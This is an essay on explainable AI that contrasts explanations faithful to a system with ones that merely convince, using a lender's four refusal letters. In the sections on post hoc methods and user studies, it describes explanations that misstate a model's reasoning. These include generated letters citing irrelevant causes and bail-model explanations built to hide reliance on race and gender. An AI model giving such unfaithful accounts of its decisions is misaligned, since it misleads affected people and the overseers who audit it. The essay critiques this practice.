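# Explainable AI: must an explanation be true of the system, or only convincing to the person who receives it?

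## What does a demand for explainable AI ask for?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on methods that help people understand how an AI system reached a particular output. People have wanted such methods since at least the 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems have no such rules. A training procedure sets their internal numbers from examples, and the engineers who ran it often cannot tell why, for example, the system accepts one applicant and refuses another.

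Ethics guidelines, company principles and some laws now call for explanations of what AI systems do, especially where the output affects a loan, a diagnosis or a prison sentence. They seldom specify what an explanation must achieve. It may have to report correctly what happened in the system, or it may only have to be convincing and useful to the person who receives it, who could be an applicant, a doctor, an auditor or a developer. These are different demands, as a very small example can show.

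### One refusal and four letters

Suppose that a lender computes a score from three inputs:

Score = 4 × income (in tens of thousands) − 6 × missed payments − 9 × postcode flag

The flag is 1 for applicants whose postcode is on the lender's list and 0 for everyone else. The lender grants a loan at a score of 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and a flagged postcode scores 16 − 6 − 9 = 1, so the lender refuses, and the applicant asks why. The lender could answer with any of four letters:

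- the credit-history letter: "Your credit history is too short."
- the income letter: "With an income of 62,500 you would have got the loan."
- the postcode letter: "Without the postcode flag you would have got the loan."
- the formula letter, which contains the formula above and nothing else.

The credit-history letter would give a false account of the refusal, even if the applicant's history is short, because the lender's formula does not use length of credit history. Thirty more years of it would leave the score at 1. Most people would still believe the letter, since lenders often consider how long someone has been borrowing.

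The income letter is correct (25 − 6 − 9 = 10) and easy to accept, and it gives the applicant something to aim at. But the applicant won't learn from it that the postcode took off nine points, more than the missed payment did. The postcode letter is also correct (16 − 6 = 10), but unwelcome. From it, the applicant learns that a neighbour just beyond the boundary, with the same income and the same missed payment, would get the loan, which the applicant could use in a complaint.

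Both letters are counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. Both leave out the missed payment, even though it lowered the applicant's score by six points. The lender could not truthfully write a letter of the same form about it, because without the missed payment the score would have been 7 and the lender would still have said no.

The formula letter leaves nothing out. A reader comfortable with arithmetic can work out the income letter, the postcode letter and a great many others from it. But many applicants could not do this, or would not know what a "postcode flag" is.

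The letters differ in faithfulness, plausibility and intelligibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the system reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Intelligibility is whether the recipient can understand it. An explanation can be intelligible without being convincing, as the credit-history letter is to an applicant who has seen the formula and knows the letter is wrong. An explanation can also be plausible but unwelcome. Applicants may be furious about the postcode letter even though they readily believe it, since the lender had no reason to invent it.

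### Three kinds of fact

"True" also needs care, because an explanation can state different kinds of facts. It can describe the system's internal process, for example, that it multiplies the income by four, then subtracts nine for the flag. It can describe the system's input-output behaviour, meaning which output follows from which input, however the system computes it. Or it can describe the world outside the system, for example, that people in the flagged postcodes default more often than others.

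Two systems can make the same decisions by different processes. If the lender replaced the formula with a table listing the answer for every possible combination of inputs, every decision would stay the same, but the lender would no longer subtract anything. The income letter and the postcode letter would still be true, but the formula letter would no longer describe how the lender decides. We can infer even less about the process from a single counterfactual. Another lender might ignore postcodes and subtract 15 for each missed payment. Our applicant would score 16 − 15 = 1 there, or 25 − 15 = 10 with an income of 62,500, so that lender could truthfully send an identical income letter.

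Facts about the world answer the demand even less well. If people in the flagged postcodes default more often, that may explain why somebody put the flag into the formula, but the applicant would not learn from it that the flag is there.

| Letter | True of the system? | Plausible? | Intelligible? | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | No | Yes | Yes | At most a fact about the applicant |
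| Income | Yes, but omits the postcode | Yes | Yes | Behaviour |
| Postcode | Yes, but omits the missed payment | Yes, though unwelcome | Yes | Behaviour |
| Formula | Yes | Depends on the reader | To some readers | Internal process |

### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers were slow to give these properties separate names. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation is as close to the underlying model as its format allows. That format might be a decision tree with fewer than ten levels. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that closeness to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or expectations. It need not be deceitful. If a researcher cuts a forty-level tree to ten levels so that people can read it, the shorter tree counts as persuasive.

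Herman worried that researchers commonly tested their explanations on people, who understand and trust a model better when it matches what they already expect. Where the expectation is wrong, an explanation can score well by agreeing with the mistake. Researchers then publish and copy the methods that score well, and the field may drift away from accuracy without anyone intending it. As one remedy, Herman proposed producing the most accurate explanation first and adapting it to the reader in a separate step, so that researchers control how much accuracy they trade for ease of understanding. Herman's position paper reported no experiment, but the lender's case shows how the problem could arise. Applicants asked to rate the four letters might well put the credit-history letter near the top.

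The terms now in general use owe much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on systems that process language. They defined plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they complained that many authors conflated the two. (Other writers use "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" for roughly the same thing as faithfulness.) They also argued that human judges should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The applicant does not understand the model, and so cannot tell from the letters alone that the credit-history letter is false and the income letter is true.

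Later authors kept both terms and sometimes ranked them. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) says that explanation methods need to have faithfulness built in, and treats plausibility as important but dispensable. Intelligibility has received less attention as a separate property. Herman's "persuasive" covers both making an explanation understandable and making it convincing, and the formula letter shows why one would want to separate the two. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of work that describes the internal features of language models in words, separates them by listing readability as its own item for human judges to assess, because a description can be accurate and still incomprehensible.

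### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

The lender's formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for people to follow its steps from input to output. Short decision trees are another common example. Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in several hundred inputs. No one can follow the network's steps, so the lender has to run a separate method after the decision to produce a post hoc explanation. The method might change the inputs a little at a time until the refusal becomes an acceptance, and report the change as a counterfactual. Or it might produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Anyone could read these numbers directly from the old formula (16 for income, −6 for the missed payment and −9 for the postcode), but for the network they are estimates that may not match what it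 did.

Some post hoc methods hardly address that question. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a second component, trained on examples of textual explanations, writes an explanation of the model's decision. The component learns to produce text that sounds like a typical explanation, but nothing in its training guarantees that the text matches the model. If trained on old refusal letters, it could easily produce a letter to our applicant citing a short credit history, even if that played no part in the decision.

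The distinction between interpretable models and post hoc methods does not settle which explanations are faithful and which are only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a neural network that give different weights to different words of the input. Researchers had thought the weights showed the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on this. Rizzo and colleagues replace the sharp division with a gradient based on how easily people can design explanations for a model. An interpretable model makes a faithful explanation possible and lets an inspector check it, but someone still has to decide to send it. In the loan case, the formula is completely transparent, yet the lender can still send the credit-history letter.

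### What the ethical principles ask for

Most documents that ask for explainability make two demands, sometimes in a single phrase: that an explanation be true of the system and that it be convincing to the person who receives it.

The best-known formulation in ethics comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* recounts how they took four principles from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respect for autonomy, and justice) and added a fifth for AI, explicability. It covers both how the system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, quotes one of their recommendations, that individuals should have a way to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process". "Factual" concerns truth. So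 does "of the decision-making process", which, if taken strictly, requires facts about the process as well as the behaviour. "Clear" concerns the recipient's understanding. "Direct" could concern either, though it is hard to call the income letter direct when it avoids mentioning the postcode. By this standard, the credit-history letter fails because it is not factual, and the bare formula fails for many applicants because it is not clear to them.

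The European Commission's expert group on AI also made explicability one of its principles in its 2019 guidelines. The group asks that people be able to understand and trace a system's decisions, and that explanations suit the recipient's expertise. Tracing a decision means following the steps the system took, so an explanation that lets people do this must be true of the system. Suiting the recipient's expertise should change only the wording and amount of detail, but the requirement as worded does not rule out changing the content.

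The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in May 2024) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It calls on those who deploy or operate AI to give "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the "factors, processes and/or logic that led to" an output, so that the people affected can understand it. It therefore asks for information that is both causal and clear to the recipient. A short credit history would not qualify, because it did not lead to the refusal. But the "and/or" means that a lender could claim to comply by naming one factor and leaving out the logic. The clause also applies only "where feasible and useful", and it doesn't specify who must find the information useful. A separate clause, without that proviso, asks for information that lets people challenge an output that adversely affects them, and the income letter alone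 would give an applicant very little to challenge.

According to the OECD's commentary on this principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, explainability means that people can understand how an outcome "was arrived at". A provider may consider offering, among other things, the main factors, the determinant factors, and the reason why similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome. For our applicant, the postcode letter gives that reason, since the neighbour's circumstances look the same in every other respect. The demand does not generally include source code. The commentary also warns that requiring explainability may reduce a system's accuracy, because its builders may have to cut the variables down to a number that humans can understand. This warning makes sense only if the explanation has to match the system, since a lender that needed only a convincing letter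 could use the most complicated network available without losing accuracy.

Robbins, who thinks a general principle of explicability is misdirected, collects several more examples. The Public Voice, a coalition set up by a privacy organisation, says individuals have a right of access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". This is about the closest any of these documents comes to demanding only that an explanation be true. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, wants AI in judicial decisions to provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". An explanation is "satisfactory" if it satisfies its recipient, but an auditor also needs something to check it against. Google promises "relevant explanations" without elaborating.

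None of this wording encourages anyone to make up an explanation. The drafters probably took truth for granted, as people usually do when they ask for a reason, and chose adjectives to prevent the problem they expected, which was that experts would give explanations nobody else could understand. The texts tend to emphasize truth when they describe an explanation's content and the recipient's needs when they describe its form. But a company that has to show compliance will find it far easier to show that customers understood a letter than that the letter was faithful to the system, and the passages quoted here set out no way to check whether it was faithful.

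### A principle, or a means to other principles?

Philosophers have also argued over whether explainability belongs on a list of ethical principles. Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2023), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, say that it does not. They accept that it is a key demand, but they see it as an epistemic requirement for taking the real principles into account, and as an ethical demand that can be derived from those principles. For example, a regulator who wants to apply the principle of justice to the lender must first find out that the postcode flag exists. If anything is wrong with the flag, it is the injustice, which the explanation brings to light.

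*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* takes the opposite view, specifically for medicine. It argues that principles in medical ethics have always been mid-level, mediating between the most general moral norms and the circumstances of the clinic, and that explicability is one of them. It calls explicability an "enabling principle" because it connects technical demands on AI to the requirements of ethical theory. The two positions seem closer than their conclusions suggest, since an enabling principle is also justified by what it enables. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed the reasons given for and against ethically requiring explainability in AI systems that support medical decisions and found no clear agreement.

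The dispute matters somewhat to the question of truth. If explainability is a means, then how accurate an explanation has to be, and about what, depends on its purpose. The income letter is enough for an applicant who only wants to know what salary to wait for, but not for an inspector looking for discrimination. If explainability is a principle in its own right, the applicant might have a claim to the truth about the refusal even if knowing it would serve no other purpose.

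### The two readings

On the truth reading, an explanation meets a demand for explainability only if it correctly reports facts about how the system produced its output. On the plausibility reading, it is enough that the recipient finds the explanation convincing, satisfying or useful.

The truth and plausibility readings disagree most sharply about the credit-history letter. It fails the truth reading even if the applicant is content with it, but the applicant's contentment is enough for it to pass the plausibility reading. The income letter passes both, which should trouble anyone who holds a simple version of the truth reading, because a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out. The formula letter is entirely true but useless to an applicant who cannot read it. The postcode letter shows that the plausibility reading is imprecise, since the applicant may find the letter convincing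 and useful but not at all satisfying.

People who need to find something out about the system tend to favor the truth reading. They include developers looking for faults, auditors, and researchers in language processing and machine learning. According to *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024), the main goal of an explanation for these researchers is often insight into the model's decision process. Herman connects the truth reading with transparency as a public value, and so with scholars of law and policy. The plausibility reading comes more naturally to those who design systems for users and judge an explanation by what users then do, and to firms that want their customers' trust. Few people defend it explicitly. More often, researchers and companies adopt it by default when they measure only how users respond. Most of the works that Jacovi and Goldberg considered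 did not name the criterion they were applying.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can be useful without being true. A system highlights words in a text to show what its answer was based on. When the answer is right, it highlights random but meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and they do better at their task than they would without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. On the plausibility reading, at least where "useful" is the test, these are good explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. They write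 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

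## Is an explanation good enough if it satisfies the person who receives it?

The better defences of the plausibility reading start from a doubt about the truth reading. If nobody can give a strictly true explanation of what a large neural network did, a rule that accepts only true explanations will leave applicants with no explanation at all. Hardly anyone would argue openly for the simpler view that a lender may send the credit-history letter as long as the applicant believes it.

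### The argument from opaque models

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez bases an argument on this doubt. He starts with factivity, the condition that an explanation must consist of true statements. Philosophers of science have generally insisted on this condition. Without it, they would have to accept that phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released, explains fire.

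Páez then argues that nobody can meet the condition for the individual decisions of an opaque model. Stating the true causes of an output requires access to the process behind it, which in a deep network may involve millions of interdependent numbers. An engineer can inspect all of them and still be unable to say what led to a particular refusal. The engineer can truthfully describe the network's general design and purpose, but an applicant still won't know why the lender said no. Researchers can offer a proxy model, a simpler model that behaves much like the original over some range of cases. Since it only approximates the original, it is strictly speaking false.

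Páez concludes that explanation, in the strict sense, is the wrong goal. People ask for explanations because they want to understand, and understanding does not have to rest on truths alone. An underground railway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way, as long as the lines, stations and interchanges are right. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough" because they depart from the truth only where it doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. How closely they must match the truth depends on the recipients' expertise, their purposes and how much time they have, a factor Páez thought researchers had entirely neglected.

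The step about access is open to dispute. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What Is Interpretability?*, argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. A complete list of a network's weights and operations, together with the input, entails the output, and every item on the list is true. In reply, Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, says that nobody can verify which weights the network is using, because many different settings would predict equally well. This seems wrong for the firm that runs the network. The training data may not determine the weights, but the firm can read them from its own file. Páez is more convincing when he says that nobody can relate the weights to the original inputs in a way that makes sense. A printout of every weight would be like the formula letter, but too long for anyone to understand, including the lender.

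Some true statements about an opaque system are easy to obtain. If the lender now uses a network, it can check the income letter by resubmitting the application with an income of 62,500. If the network accepts it, the letter is strictly true, however little anyone knows about the weights. Páez would answer that the letter is not an explanation, because the applicant learns from it how to change the output but not why the output changes. His argument therefore threatens the truth reading mainly when people want the internal process explained. Factivity is much less of an obstacle when facts about input-output behaviour are enough.

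### How false may a useful model be?

Some critics think post hoc methods rationalise a system's outputs, which is worse than explaining them approximately. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that the reasons these methods produce are not necessarily the actual reasons behind an output, and that people come away with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system. Rudin, a computer scientist whom Páez quotes, adds that a post hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original model perfectly could replace it.

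Defenders of post hoc methods can reply that, by this standard, a good deal of science would provide no understanding either. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but a student who learns the law better understands why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Biologists studying why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours used a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Neither assumption is remotely true of bats, but the model helps to show that sharing food can benefit a bat in the long run if others return the favour. Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealisations. Some make a model simple enough to follow. Others mark a factor as unimportant by setting it to zero, or remove real influences so that one pattern stands out.

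LIME, a post hoc method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits this description fairly well. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, such as a loan application, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original input most heavily. The model itself does not compute this sum, and the sum may predict badly for very different applicants. LIME can still reveal something real about the model, as in one demonstration where it showed that a model for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

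This defence allows some inaccuracy. Suppose that, for applicants close to ours, the lender's network in effect adds 15.8 points for income, subtracts 6.1 for the missed payment and 8.8 for the postcode, and adds 0.1 for all other inputs combined, giving a score of 1.0. A summary rounds the first three figures to 16, −6 and −9 and omits the rest. Every figure in the summary is slightly wrong, but the applicant can still learn which inputs mattered, in which direction and roughly how much.

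The same summary would be a poor basis for the postcode letter. According to the summary, the applicant would score 16 − 6 = 10 without the flag and get the loan, but the network would give 15.8 − 6.1 + 0.1 = 9.8, and the lender would refuse again. So the summary is true enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the postcode counts, but not for an applicant thinking of moving house.

None of this justifies the credit-history letter. An idealisation may treat a small influence as zero, but it still has to identify the difference-makers, the factors that really affect the result. The letter presents an input with no influence as the whole cause and leaves out all the inputs that had some.

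Two examples that Páez discusses show the same difference. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard says that someone who thinks vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. Páez counters that an engineer can surely understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, even though that theory is strictly false. Both judgements seem right, and they don't conflict, because the engineer uses a false theory to find the real cause, while the homeowner has the wrong cause. The applicant who believes the credit-history letter has the wrong cause too.

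The income letter is a harder case, because an idealisation may also leave out factors that do make a difference, to bring out a pattern of interest. The lender could claim that applicants are interested in what they can change, and that they can change their income more easily than their address. But scientists who idealise usually choose the pattern they want to understand, whereas the lender chooses on the applicant's behalf and has its own reasons for preferring not to discuss postcodes. The comparison with science is therefore much less useful for deciding which truths a lender may withhold than for deciding which falsehoods are harmless.

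Scientists trust the gas law because they have tested it and know roughly where it stops being accurate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that different post hoc methods often identify different inputs as most important to the same output, and they cannot all be right. An approximation can give real understanding, but someone has to check each one, however convincingly it is presented.

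### Understanding as something a person can do

If an explanation only has to be true enough to produce understanding, we need a way to tell whether it has done so. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes that the field drop the word "explainable" and speak of "understandable AI". Researchers already use "explanation" for sets of rules, decision trees and typical examples, and he doubts that any definition could cover them all. They are all meant to produce understanding.

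He treats understanding as a success that other people can observe, so a feeling of having understood is not enough. People who understand a system can say what it would have done with a different input. They may also be able to repair it, get the result they want from it, or game it.

This is a stricter test than the word "pragmatic" may suggest. Suppose our applicant has read the income letter and must predict what the lender, using its original formula, would decide about two other people. One is the neighbour just outside the flagged area, with the same income and missed payment, who scores 10 and gets the loan. The other lives in the flagged area, earns 50,000 and has missed no payments, and so scores 20 − 9 = 11 and also gets the loan. The applicant has no good way to work out either answer from the income letter. An applicant with the credit-history letter would ask how long each person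 had been borrowing, which has no bearing on the decision. Only the formula letter would reliably lead a reader who could use it to the right answers.

Researchers often call this property simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do on other inputs. Those predictions are checked against the system's actual output, so an explanation can do well only by conveying something true about the system's behaviour. Páez drops the requirement that every statement in an explanation be true, but his test for understanding still requires some truth.

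Many popular methods do badly on this test. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who asked participants to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. People who had seen only counterfactual explanations did no better at either task than people who had seen none. Explanations in the form of rules helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict new advice. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output, and found that they helped people very little in predicting the output for new images. A survey by Keane and colleagues (2021) found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a study with users.

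These results count against the income letter, which is true and probably the most welcome of the four letters. For most users, Páez would rather provide a simplified version of the whole model, such as a short decision tree that they can apply to their own cases. In his earlier article, he requires such simplifications to be as faithful to the original as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". He also rejects any "purely subjective sense of explanation", and warns that explanations tailored to what users prefer and expect are prone to oversimplification and bias.

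### What people ask for, and what sounds right to them

Another defence of the plausibility reading is based on how people explain things to one another. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found several patterns. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They select one or two causes from many and rarely expect a complete account. Explaining is also social, in that speakers adjust what they say to what they think the listener already knows. People generally find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

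Each of our correct counterfactual letters answers a question of the kind Miller describes. If the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour?", the lender should mention the postcode. If the applicant asks why a colleague with the same street and record but an income of 62,500 got a loan, the lender should mention income. Neither answer needs to mention the missed payment. The formula letter is complete but answers neither question directly. Miller's findings therefore give the lender a good reason to leave out some of the true causes, but no reason to mention something that wasn't a cause.

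According to research reviewed in *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025), people favour explanations that are simple, fit what they already believe and single out something abnormal. The credit-history letter is simple and fits what most people believe about lenders, so people would probably favour it for reasons unrelated to how the lender decided.

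Meske and colleagues nevertheless want explanations that suit their recipients better. They propose "Explanatory AI", in which a language model tells users why a recommendation makes sense in their own situation. It would complement existing methods, which they regard as useful mainly to technical specialists. In the 2025 version of the proposal, they are unusually explicit that such systems put "contextual plausibility over strict algorithmic correspondence".

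In their own example, a hospital system recommends a lower dose of medication. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, gives +0.12 for the patient's age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. The friendlier version attributes the recommendation to consistently good blood pressure and declining kidneys. But blood pressure and kidney function have opposite signs, so whichever sign favors a lower dose, one of them counted against the recommendation. The friendlier version also leaves out age, which had the second-largest share. A nurse who read it would have a medically reasonable argument for the lower dose but a wrong idea of what the system had relied on.

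The evidence for the proposal is thin. Meske and colleagues interviewed and observed six nursing staff in Germany, for a project to build guidance for untrained carers. The staff wanted plain language, videos, translation and help with phrasing their records. None asked how a model works, which the article cites as confirmation that fidelity is not users' main concern. But a carer who wants a video about applying a bandage is asking for instruction, and these requests don't show what the same carer would want to know about a system that had refused her a loan. Supporters and critics of the plausibility reading could both cite the researchers' observation that some carers felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even when they did not fully understand the logic behind it.

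In a later, much more careful version of the article, Meske and colleagues separate plausibility from four other criteria: fidelity, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge, and usefulness for responsible decisions. When a language model explains another system's decision, the factors it presents as decisive must have been decisive. It may leave out detail, but it must never assert reasons that the system's decision does not support. This version would rule out the blood-pressure explanation above, and certainly the credit-history letter.

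### What convincing explanations do to people

People can be satisfied with a reason that explains nothing. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a university copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they were given the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when told about the rush. So people seem to have let an empty reason pass when the favour was small and to have paid more attention when it was larger. Someone refused a loan also has more at stake, and would surely pay more attention to the reason.

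Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got "placebic" explanations, which had the form of an explanation but contained no information. The placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. However, the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and little was at stake in accepting a food recommendation. The study makes the effect credible for low-stakes software, but extending it to courts and banks without further evidence would be rash.

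People also overestimate how much they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked participants to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants' ratings dropped after they had to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories. This is a problem for researchers who evaluate an explanation by asking people whether they understood it. But participants noticed the gap once they tried to explain the device, so an evaluator could ask applicants to explain a refusal in their own words before they rate the letter that explains it.

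In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) used a bail model that relied on race and gender, and produced explanations that closely matched its outputs without mentioning either. They could do this because other information about a defendant, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. They showed the explanations to law students, who would not have trusted a model that used race or gender. By the paper's measure, the misleading explanations increased trust almost tenfold. The students had sensible standards for a bail model, but they applied them to a description that hid its use of race and gender.

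The form of an explanation can also affect how much users rely on a system. In the later version of their article, Meske and colleagues cite research in which numerical explanations, such as measures of certainty, could help users notice errors, while verbal ones made users rely on a system more, sometimes too much. Combining the two increased blind trust. Replacing charts with fluent paragraphs could therefore encourage users to rely too much on a system.

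Together, the experiments are good evidence that satisfaction and trust can rise whether or not the explanation is informative, and whether or not the system deserves trust. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses them as the measure of a good explanation. They still have some value, because a person who finds an explanation baffling or insulting may stop reading and so gain nothing from it, even if it is true. The law students also trusted the bail model because they thought the explanation showed what the model relied on. If they had learned that it concealed the model's use of race and gender, they would presumably have lost that trust. Recipients may also care whether an explanation is true, even when they cannot check.

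### Fewer appeals

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study, conducted with Trinity College Dublin, in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Participants gave all their ratings on seven-point scales.

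| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large changes for a few lines of text, although the average participant who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing. Explaining how the AI worked in general lowered the intention to appeal nearly as much as explaining the recommendation itself. But litigants could hardly tell from a general explanation alone whether the court had made a mistake in their own case.

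The researchers estimate that feeling respected explained 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, more than anything else did. People seem to have felt that a court which explained itself was taking them seriously. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people in two experiments regarded proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human one, but that the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave litigants a hearing or made decisions that were easier to interpret.

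Whether a drop in appeals is good depends on which rulings people stop appealing. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that contesting rulings helps to correct errors and that allowing litigants to do so respects their dignity. A useful explanation would discourage appeals against sound rulings and encourage them against mistaken ones. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people want from automated decisions, expected explanations to do both. One called an explanation the foundation of an appeal, and another said that someone who receives one might realise there is no reason to appeal. The Dublin averages compare explained rulings with unexplained ones but do not separate sound rulings from mistaken ones, so they are compatible with either a real improvement in people's judgement or a general calming effect that leaves more errors uncorrected.

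People facing a real penalty might also read an explanation more critically than people who only imagine losing a case, as the people at the copying machine seem to have done when the favour was larger. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how people have evaluated AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting.

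### A crude view and a careful one

The experiments are strong evidence against the crude view that any satisfying explanation is good enough. They are much weaker evidence against Páez's view, which requires that simplifications stay as close to the system as they can, that their makers admit where they fail, and that recipients be able to use them. The two views are easy to confuse because both make the quality of an explanation depend on its effect on people, but that effect is a feeling in the crude view and an ability in Páez's. Herman's worry about explanations that flatter people's expectations and Jacovi and Goldberg's objections to using human judges both apply to the crude view. Few critics address Páez's view directly.

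The test for understanding has its own weakness, which the bail experiment helps to expose. Suppose the lender's flagged postcodes are exactly those more than ten kilometres from any of its branches. The lender could send a letter that gives the original formula but replaces the postcode flag with "lives more than ten kilometres from a branch". Applicants who could do the arithmetic would predict every current decision correctly and pass the test, although the system does not use distance. The mistake would show only if something changed. If the lender opened a branch next door to our applicant, the applicant would expect the nine points back, but the system would still subtract them.

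Páez anticipates part of this. He says that a simplified model must be "causal enough" for users to see how its parts depend on one another, and that the context determines how deep the causal knowledge has to go. He thinks people may tolerate more spurious correlations in some contexts. An applicant who only wants to know whether to apply this month could probably accept the distance letter, but a regulator who relied on it would look for discrimination in the wrong place.

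## Which purposes of explanation require it to be true of the system?

If the distance letter can serve an applicant but not a regulator, then whether an explanation has to be true depends partly on what people want to do with it. We can test this by supposing that our applicant believes the credit-history letter and never discovers that it is false, and then asking whether the letter would still serve each purpose.

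### Getting a different result, or contesting this one

The letter would not help an applicant who hopes to do better next time. The applicant might open a credit card, wait five years for a longer history, and still score 1. A missed payment on the new card would bring the score down to −5. The income letter gives the applicant a target that works. The formula letter is better still for someone who can use it, because it shows that an income of 47,500 is enough if the old missed payment drops off the record (19 − 9 = 10).

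The credit-history letter would be no more help to an applicant who wants to contest the refusal. If the applicant's history is short, there seems to be nothing to contest. If it is long, the applicant can prove it with twenty years of statements, and the lender can accept them all and refuse again.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation on these two purposes and a related one, having a say in what the rules are. She calls the ability to do all three "informed self-advocacy". Her example of someone without it is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can't answer it or see how he might have avoided it. She argues that people hold this right against institutions that have authority over them and that they can't realistically avoid, including some private ones. For self-advocacy, an explanation must be "both true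 and intelligible". People who act on a false explanation change their behaviour without getting nearer their goals, or fail to hold the decision-maker to account.

For Vredenburgh, a high-level description of the rules is often enough, even if it is only approximately true, because the whole truth would cost institutions too much and overwhelm most recipients. Her example is an Australian government program that looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months on benefits. Anyone who knows this method can see why the program sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, without knowing how it handled any one case. A false description of the method would have concealed the mistake, however reassuring it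 was.

For some purposes, Vredenburgh asks for more than the facts about the system. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to make of the score. They would also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant. Similarly, an applicant who learns about the postcode flag may not know whether it is objectionable until the lender explains why it is there.

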